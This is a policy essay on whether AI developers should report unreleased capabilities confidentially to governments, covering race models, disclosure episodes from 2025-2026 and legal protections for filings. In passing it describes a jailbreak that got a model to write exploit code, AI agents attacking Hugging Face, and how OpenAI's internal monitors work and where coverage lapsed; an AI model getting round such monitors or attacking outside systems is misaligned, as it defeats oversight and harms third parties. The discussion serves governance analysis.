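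In one worked case, with *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6, and safer when it is below. If the smallest lead decides everything, two states that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners. Once luck matters, cutting corners helps them much less, so both quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly. Openness doesn't always add much risk, even in a highly decisive race. With the same settings and no luck at all, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% under both kinds of knowledge.

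It is hard to judge how decisive a race over AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. Training a bigger model by a familiar method looks like the first case, and inventing a way to automate research looks more like the second. If so, announcing a bigger training run would provoke rivals more than announcing automated research, even though automated research sounds more alarming.

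Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with examples from the Cold War. Before October 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite program, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave his own program low priority. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead. Eisenhower then gave the American program higher priority, and it put a satellite in orbit within four months. By contrast, South Africa hid its nuclear weapons program, stored its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. No rival raced to match it, and other countries responded moderately because they didn't know how far it had got.

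These two cases are the best historical evidence for the objection. But the researchers picked one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, so the examples show how the logic could work, not how often it does. South Africa's success in avoiding a race also won't reassure anyone who thinks the world should have known about its bombs.

### Guessing in the dark

Secrecy can also start a race. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check, and its air force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned that they had been wrong, they had built 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a race between rivals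 who could not observe each other's capabilities, in which the weaker side's exaggeration made things worse.

Fear of a rival's unknown progress also drove the first nuclear program. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1947 Newsweek article in which Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

A developer in the same position today can't see a competitor's internal models, only that the competitor has stopped publishing research, is buying huge amounts of computing power and says that major advances are coming. If the developer wrongly assumes the worst, an accurate report would slow it down, provided the report was credible. Khrushchev's claim was a disclosure of sorts, and a boast about an unreleased model that outsiders can't verify could do similar damage.

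Accurate information can also persuade a laggard to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries able to build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, accept limits in return for help with civilian technology. The gap between them and the nuclear powers is public, so a race would be futile. But the threat of international retaliation also restrained these countries, and companies don't face that threat. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding whether to use a technology before they have made it safe, likewise finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

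A leader that knows its rivals are far behind should feel less pressure to race, too. Bostrom notes that a country that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible may do best to advance at the slowest pace that keeps its lead, since its discoveries eventually leak and help the others. It can choose that pace only if it knows how advanced the others are.

A developer with disappointing internal models won't volunteer the news, because it has investors to keep happy, while a developer with an impressive model has good reason to talk. Voluntary disclosure therefore tends to reveal leads and hide shortfalls, the mixture most likely to alarm competitors. A rule requiring every developer to report the same things would reveal the shortfalls too.

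### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

An experiment published in July 2026 offers some direct evidence on how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose between "safe" and "unsafe" development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

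The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a 90% maximum risk chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 people, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis, other things being equal. Being ahead also seemed to make players more careful if both had just played safe, but that result barely reached statistical significance in one version and missed it in another.

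The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The experiment also didn't compare openness with secrecy, since every player could see what the opponent was doing. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disasters in the race models hurt everyone.

Players who had seen an opponent choose safely were more likely to switch to safe play themselves, the reverse of Bostrom's norm hazard. This still suggests that a report that a competitor tests its internal models thoroughly, and lets human experts review what those models write, could encourage care even if a report of its benchmark scores encouraged haste.

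*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, advises AI companies to share less, because limiting information can reduce hype and the number of companies able to compete at the frontier. It also notes that companies can publish withheld information later but can't take back what they have published. Its examples of information that sped up the field are OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT and the Chinchilla paper on training models efficiently. Because these are two models and a method, they are weak evidence about the effect of a short report on a model that stays private. The paper also expects races to be weaker when the leading companies are cautious and recognise each other as cautious. Companies can't recognise this in each other if they keep their safety practices secret.

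### Agreements to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The leaders of several other American companies supported him. Later that month the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models when companies would do this out of self-interest. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm gets above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

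A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Both firms' profits therefore grow faster when they race than when they pace along the threshold, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both firms if the *effective hazard*, roughly the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it really is, is at least as large as this difference. For example, if profits would grow by 20% a year with both firms at full speed, and safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), pacing lowers profit growth by 10 percentage points. Both firms should then prefer pacing if the hazard from racing is above about 10% a year.

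Each firm is tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high, and either can be an equilibrium in between. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when each firm's newest capabilities are hidden from its rival for a fixed period before deployment, as happens when companies use models internally first.

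The longer a firm can cheat without a response, the more it gains. If developing safely means advancing at half speed, a firm that secretly goes at full speed for six months builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival sees anything. If the delay is a year, the lead is six months. In the model, capability never speeds up research, so a company whose hidden AI system was helping to build the next one could gain even more.

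This is the best recent argument that secrecy fuels racing, but it has two limits. First, when the hazard is low, firms race however much they know about each other, so transparency helps only if they believe the danger is considerable. Second, rivals are the ones who need the information, so a report that California keeps confidential does not reassure them unless an official is allowed to tell each company that the others are keeping to the agreed pace.

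Armstrong and colleagues noticed this difficulty in their own model. They suggested that teams might guard their private knowledge when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, but added in a footnote that such secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. *The IAEA Solution* considers pacts in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Whether such a pact holds without outside enforcement depends partly on the size of the gap between the two sides, which they could hardly judge without good information about each other. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, rivals may have the most trouble getting the information they need for an agreement during a race, when they most need to reach one.

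### Could a confidential report make a government race?

Sending a report only to an official keeps it from competing companies, as long as nobody leaks it. But governments race too, and a private report could prompt the official's own government to do so. The air force estimate that helped set off the American missile program was private, and the officials who approved the Manhattan Project didn't need press reports to know what a bomb might do.

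The 2013 model looks worse for disclosure when applied to governments than to companies. If a government doesn't know what its own country's developers can do, a confidential report moves it from knowing nobody's capability to knowing its own side's. That change raised the chance of disaster from 38% to 63% in the first example. The model fits governments only loosely, because they already know a good deal from released AI systems. It also assumes that even an ignorant team chooses how careful to be, whereas a government that has never heard of an AI system can't choose how carefully anyone handles it.

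The report's contents would also affect how much the government cares about winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and a country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. *W* plays the same role as enmity in the older model, where more enmity always means more danger. An official who reads that AI systems now do most of a company's research might conclude that the leader will pull away for good, and raise their estimate of *W* without learning anything about a foreign rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

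Whether disclosure makes rivals race faster depends heavily on who reads the filing. The state offices that receive the quarterly summaries have neither the money nor the authority to start a national AI program, but a federal security agency could press for one. Such an agency is also best placed to protect a powerful model from theft, so moving reports to Washington would weaken the security objection but strengthen the racing objection.

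A government can't learn from domestic companies' reports how far behind the foreign competition is, which is the fact that would do most to calm it. In 1957 Washington needed an accurate count of Soviet missiles, which no reporting duty on American firms could have provided. An official who learns from a filing that an American model has made a large advance, but has only rumours about Chinese models, may reasonably fear that China has made a similar advance.

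The foreign government may also get hold of the filing. If its spies stole a page of benchmark scores, it would learn that it was behind and by how much, but nothing about the developer's precautions. Including the precautions could reassure it, provided the filing described them only in general terms and left out how the monitoring worked.

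## What followed when developers disclosed unreleased capabilities voluntarily?

Developers who warn about the dangers of disclosure have also disclosed a good deal that no law required. Between July 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made five prominent announcements about what their unreleased models could do, and rivals, hackers and governments had time to react to most of them. This evidence is limited because nobody knows what would have happened without the announcements. Companies also choose what to announce and presumably keep quiet when they expect trouble, so these cases probably make disclosure look safer than it would be if the law required it.

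### A gold medal in mathematics, July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which fewer than 9% of human contestants reach. The model solved five of the six problems, and three former medallists who marked its proofs gave it 35 of 42 points. The researchers attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to giving the model more computing power while it works on an answer. They gave no further details of the method, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the approach remained unclear.

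OpenAI also withheld the model itself. Sam Altman said the company would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. He wanted to set accurate expectations for GPT-5, which was about to launch. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted this and concluded that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. Narayanan and Kapoor later estimated the gap between the frontier and the public at a few months at most, and Altman's remark is a small piece of evidence against that estimate.

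It is hard to find a rival that OpenAI's announcement of its International Math Olympiad gold medal pushed into a race. The Decoder reported rumours that Google DeepMind had also earned gold, a year after its systems had taken silver. If the rumours were right, OpenAI's closest competitor already knew that this was possible. The haste was mostly in publicising results. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July before sharing theirs.

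### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic disclosed much more about its next big advance, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the unreleased model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic also published benchmark scores, which were much higher for Mythos Preview than for the company's next-best model.

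Anthropic withheld general access to the model and the details of unfixed flaws. For many of those flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written it by April, but can't work out the flaw from the code alone. A regulator could use the same method for any fact that is dangerous to reveal now but will later be harmless.

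Anthropic let eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. It said it did this because such capabilities would soon spread to people less careful about using them. The project gave defenders much the same head start that AI Frontiers had proposed.

A week later OpenAI began offering verified defenders a version of GPT-5.4 trained to help with more security tasks. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) treated this as a response to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said instead that the company was preparing for more capable models of its own over the next few months. OpenAI had little reason to admit that a competitor had hurried it, but later events fit its explanation. By 7 May, security tests suggested that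 GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have built such a model from scratch in a month, so it must already have been close behind. Anthropic's announcement may still have affected when OpenAI released its models and to whom.

The reaction in China gives the racing objection more support. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, publicly praised Mythos as a step that would keep America ahead of China, but put the American lead at only three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). The Next Web reported that officials in Beijing were drafting countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington moved first. In July the founder of the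 Chinese developer Z.ai predicted that China would have a model in the class of Fable, the public version of Mythos, before the first quarter of 2027, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly building a rival to Mythos (Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US*, 2026).

So Anthropic's model had become the one to beat. But Chinese developers were trying to catch up long before April, and by the summer they could also study Fable 5 as a product, so the news may have changed their target more than their speed. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* was more worried by what Anthropic withheld. The commentator argued that if leading companies stop offering their best models to the public, trailing developers can't distil those models and will struggle even to learn how the models solve problems.

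Unauthorised users also got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes them as a handful of people in a private online forum who used the model regularly, though not for hacking. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers outside the group had obtained from Mercor.

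The timing suggests that the announcement prompted the attempt, and this is the clearest case of a disclosure drawing intruders to a model. But the intruders got in through a contractor's access and an earlier leak. Anthropic had also begun sharing the model with dozens of organisations, which creates openings that a written description does not. If Anthropic had told only an official about Mythos Preview and kept the model on its own machines, the forum would not have heard the news or been able to get in the same way.

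### The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Both critics and sympathisers of Anthropic have treated what happened in June 2026 as a warning to any company that talks about dangerous capabilities. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the US government put both models under export controls, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access without approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

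The trigger was a test in which Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they sent him to Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection.

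The jailbreak doesn't seem to explain so strong a reaction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report.

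An administration official told Axios that Anthropic's models were singled out because other companies' models did not pass the bar Mythos had set. Officials knew about that bar partly because Anthropic had spent two months describing it. The company's warnings therefore probably contributed to the suspension, as TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s safety warnings may have just backfired* suggested at the time. The warnings also failed to protect the company when the problem they predicted occurred. The blogger thezvi points out in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that Anthropic's launch announcement had warned that jailbreaks of about this kind were possible.

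There were other causes too. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models and had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan describe a further dispute over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to Fortune (2026), Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak.

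*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that US officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This makes it harder to blame the suspension on Anthropic's publicity alone.

A confidential report would not have spared Anthropic this harm, because it was the government that acted on the information. Developers rarely list regulation among their objections to disclosure, perhaps because it sounds self-serving, but going 18 days without its best product harmed Anthropic more than anything rivals are known to have done in response to its disclosures. The episode ended with Anthropic promising to disclose more. It said it would give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, building on its work with the government around an executive order of 2 June.

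### OpenAI and Astra, August 2026

OpenAI still disclosed unreleased capabilities after the suspension. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before. That level means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

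It gave no test scores and didn't say which systems Astra had broken into, if any. It said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. Its stated motive was transparency towards the public and security researchers. It also needed to repair its reputation, since it had admitted less than three weeks earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

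On 18 August OpenAI published more about its defences in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. It estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also conceded that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. An attacker could learn something from this, but OpenAI described the system's structure without publishing the signals that set off an alarm.

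Rivals learned that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. A competitor determined to race could have used the delay to try to get ahead. The most prominent response from a rival came the following month, when Amodei called for pacing frontier development. OpenAI's pause may have made that call easier to accept, but the Hugging Face breach was an equally good reason for caution.

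OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and began releasing the model two days later. It reserved the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). No order like the one against Fable 5 followed. Two companies publicised alarming hacking skills within five months and only one lost its product, so announcing a dangerous capability doesn't reliably bring a crackdown. The outcomes may have differed because of the companies' relations with the White House, the lack of an alarming call about a jailbreak in OpenAI's case, or arrangements that officials had made since June.

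### A percentage and 722 manuscripts

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the figure depends on their judgement of Claude's work.

Anthropic's September figure should worry someone who fears races, because it shows both the size and the speed of an advance, though it reveals no method. Anthropic published it five days after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, and a company that wants others to see automation as urgent has reason to show how quickly it is happening. Yet a rival can also learn from the figure that it is behind. In June, South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) described Chinese developers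 trying to close the gap after Anthropic's earlier claims about self-improving AI. OpenAI had also set its own deadline for automating research. The September figure can't have started a race that Chinese developers and OpenAI were already in, though it may have intensified it.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* but withheld the model that wrote them. The company had already credited the model with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

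Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it, so this announcement is much harder to fake than a percentage or a boast like Khrushchev's about missiles. But readers can learn little from finished papers about how often the model fails unless the developer also reports every problem the model attempted. Competitors can also train on the manuscripts, though these are a tiny sample next to the millions of interactions in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, and they don't reveal the training that enabled the model to write them.

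### Why companies advertise what they say they must protect

A developer that talks about an unreleased model can impress customers, recruits and investors before it has anything to sell. Anthropic had filed to list its shares by the time of the Fable 5 suspension, shortly after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Axios reported that Elon Musk said in July that a model nearly twice as large would follow the next month. Warnings can also impress people, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. Such warnings can still be sincere. Anthropic's partners did get a chance to fix their software, and Anthropic gave up sales to the general public in the meantime.

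The companies also fairly consistently reveal that a capability exists, often with some indication of its size, and keep the method secret. A company that gives away a valuable trade secret mainly hurts itself, so if developers publish headline capabilities whenever it suits them, those facts are probably worth less as secrets than their lawyers might claim in court.

The same reasoning fails for race signaling. When an announcement makes everyone hurry, the company that made it gets the publicity while the public bears most of the extra danger. Its willingness to disclose shows that it expects to benefit, but doesn't show that disclosure is safe. Security is an intermediate case, because a theft hurts the developer first but may later hurt many others.

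Developers can also describe one model in detail and say almost nothing about another. By September, OpenAI had published two detailed posts about Astra, which it intended to release and which had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly named played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had since deactivated it. The public learned less about this model than about Astra. Outsiders also cannot infer much from a company's silence, which might conceal either a disappointing model or an excellent one.

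A mandate could fill some of these gaps by requiring reports on failures and on models a company never intends to sell, at times the company doesn't choose. It could also prescribe common measures, so officials could compare Anthropic's 26% with an equivalent figure from OpenAI or Google. Some existing disclosure requirements would add little. OpenAI probably disclosed more about Astra in its August statements than California's quarterly summary would have required, although a false statement in that summary can bring a penalty.

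If every developer had already given officials results from the same hacking tests, with safeguards on and off, the government could have compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 before it acted in June. Instead, it judged Fable 5 largely by the developer's own warnings and by calls from other companies, chiefly Amazon, one of the developer's largest investors.

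## How could a report reach overseers without reaching rivals or spies?

A confidential report goes to a named recipient whom the law bars from publishing it. Somebody still has to decide who files, what triggers a filing, which office receives it and how that office stores it. Legislators also have to choose which law keeps the document secret, who else may read it, and what the public eventually learns. One bad choice can bring back the objection that secrecy was supposed to remove, for example if hackers get into an official's email account that contains a filing.

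### Four designs

Four published proposals make most of these choices. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a blueprint for a federal law. The law would cover developers that have begun or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The group wants regular reports on one subject, the automation of AI research, because automated research could speed up the development of every other dangerous capability until regulators can't keep their standards current. The group pressed the idea again in October, while a White House task force was working out how the government should deal with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

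*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early warning system modeled on computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. A central office would collect warnings about dual-use capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing pathogens, and pass them to the agencies and companies able to prepare.

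*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on which readers should get which facts. Three of the ten researchers worked at Google DeepMind or did this work there, so the proposal partly reflects what a developer might accept. Charnock and colleagues proposed a general report for the public and more detailed ones for regulators and trusted examiners.

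| Choice | Americans for Responsible Innovation | O’Brien and colleagues | Kolt and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers above the two thresholds | Developers, contracted testers, independent researchers and whistleblowers | All frontier developers, voluntarily or by law | Developers |
| Trigger | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | Discovery of a dual-use capability | Left open | A significant change in internal use, or 90 days, whichever comes first |
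| Recipient | One or more federal bodies, not yet chosen | A central federal office, then specialist agencies | Government; other developers and outside experts get a part | Regulators and trusted examiners |
| Storage | Security that matches the sensitivity of the filing | Only the minimum needed to sort reports | Recipients must have strong security | Encrypted transfer and secure document systems |
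| Legal protection | Freedom of Information Act exemptions | A new law with liability protection | Safe harbours from liability | Confidentiality agreements and existing reporting laws |
| Public output | Summaries on safety and oversight; an annual report on the whole industry | Nothing until defenders have had time to act | Not specified | A general report, with redactions; some facts after a delay |

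### Who files, and when

A law can attach the reporting duty to a model or to a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) favours companies, because a system's abilities now depend on its software and computing power as well as the model. Attaching the duty to models would also lead to disputes over whether last month's model with better tools counts as a new one.

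The group took its timetable from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires listed companies to file public reports every quarter (Form 10-Q) and after major events, usually within four business days (Form 8-K). The blueprint keeps these deadlines but does not make the reports public.

Reports triggered by material changes matter because AI can advance a lot in a quarter. If a model learned to run experiments unaided on 2 January, a developer on a purely quarterly schedule need not mention it until spring. But the developer will usually decide which changes are material. Charnock and colleagues discuss narrowing that choice by tying reports to the safety case, the developer's written argument that its use of a model is acceptably safe. The developer would file a report when a change undermines that argument, with longer reports for bigger changes. Charnock and colleagues accept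 that such changes may come often and that the pressure could lead companies to rush their reports.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly warns that deadlines that assume a company has already finished its analysis produce unreliable reports. The association's members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. The warning is still fair, and a short first notice with details to follow would address most of it.

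Even a spy who sees only that a developer has sent the regulator an unscheduled file also learns that something important has happened there, and roughly when. None of the four designs addresses this, but each developer could easily fix it by sending a file of the same size every week, whether or not it had anything to report.

O'Brien and colleagues would also accept reports from people outside the developer. A contractor who finds an alarming ability, or an employee who thinks the company is keeping one secret, currently has no obvious office to tell and may go to the press instead. A trusted private channel could therefore reduce public leaks, though it would also bring in more reports. O'Brien and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 a year, at first mostly from five to ten companies, and estimate that an office of 15 people could handle them for about $8 million a year.

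### Who receives it, and who can look after it

Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs security good enough to protect the information, the expertise to understand it, the legal power and resources to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. California's emergency office has little expertise in AI. The federal testing centre has more but falls short on the other three.

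That centre, long known as CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre money and attention, while critics fear that politics will influence its findings. The clearinghouse that O'Brien's group describes would cost four fifths of the centre's budget.

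The group considered four government bodies that could receive the reports and saw an advantage in each. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had already received such reports. The testing centre had technical staff and no power to punish, so companies might speak more freely to it. The Energy Department had its laboratories. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already ran a system for sharing warnings about hackers, although a hacker had entered its chemical-security tool in January 2024, a few months before the proposal came out.

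The decision may fall to the White House task force. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that a committee under Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, will develop ways for developers to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Jay Clayton, the task force's leader and Director of National Intelligence, has said it is considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from early October to make recommendations. So far its leaders have talked mainly about incidents, which would not include an unannounced jump in a model's ability to do research.

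The number of people who hold a report matters as much as who they are. O'Brien's group would have the central office send each warning to a working group of agencies, and suggests it could do so all at once "via a mailing list" or by a more secure method. A mailing list would be a poor choice, since the intruder at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency read bank supervision material in officials' email for over a year. Extra copies add risk however they are sent. In the earlier invented example, one government copy added 7 percentage points to the risk of theft. On the same assumptions, a central office and five agencies, each with its own copy, would add about 33.

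However, the same group would have the central office collect only the information it needs to decide which agency should act. In its hypothetical example, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the central office, CISA confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council, and agencies then use the model to find and repair the flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves little with it. The developer's first message could be two sentences long, because the agencies need to know what the model can do but not how it was trained.

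### What stops an official from publishing it?

SB 53 exempts California's quarterly summaries from public-records requests, which allows the state to refuse a journalist or competitor who asks for one but doesn't require it to. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. But the state may share reports of critical safety incidents with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. Once a federal agency has a copy, federal law rather than California's exemption governs its disclosure.

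The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that someone has given the government. For 45 years courts read "confidential" narrowly. When the government had compelled a company to hand over information, the company's best way to keep it secret was usually to show that release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

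The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the food-stamp programme. The Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information could qualify without that assurance.

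This makes the exemption much more useful to AI developers, who would no longer need to prove that a rival could profit from their filings, as xAI struggled to do in its case against California. A reporting statute that promised secrecy would satisfy the second condition for everything filed under it. The first condition depends on the company's behaviour, because a score it has already publicised isn't private. The information must also be commercial, and a requester could argue that an account of a model deceiving its engineers isn't commercial. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm to the interest the exemption protects before withholding a record, unless another law forbids its release.

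The Trade Secrets Act often protects what a company reports to a federal agency. Under the Act, a federal employee commits a crime by revealing trade secrets or similar business information learned on the job, unless a law authorises the disclosure. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A company can't sue under the Act, but since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's documents.

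The two laws leave gaps that a reporting statute would have to fill. The Trade Secrets Act covers federal staff and a few others it names. It doesn't cover California's or New York's officials, and it probably wouldn't cover the private verifiers whom Americans for Responsible Innovation would eventually let into developers' records, so they would need their own secrecy duty, backed by a penalty. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no grounds for withholding reports from Congress, and a court can order a company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit. That last possibility is why Kolt and colleagues want safe harbours, and why O'Brien's group would model a new statute on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share warnings about cyberattacks. A safe harbour would do harm, though, if it shielded a company from people its model has hurt.

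In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. People can still ask for the Commission's documents under a separate EU law, which protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

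Most of these rules restrain honest officials but don't prevent theft. The duty to delete does help, because hackers can't steal a file that no longer exists. The four designs would be safer with a similar rule. It would fit best with the blueprint, which requires developers to keep the detailed records themselves, so an agency could destroy old filings and still consult the developers' records.

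### Should rivals see any of it?

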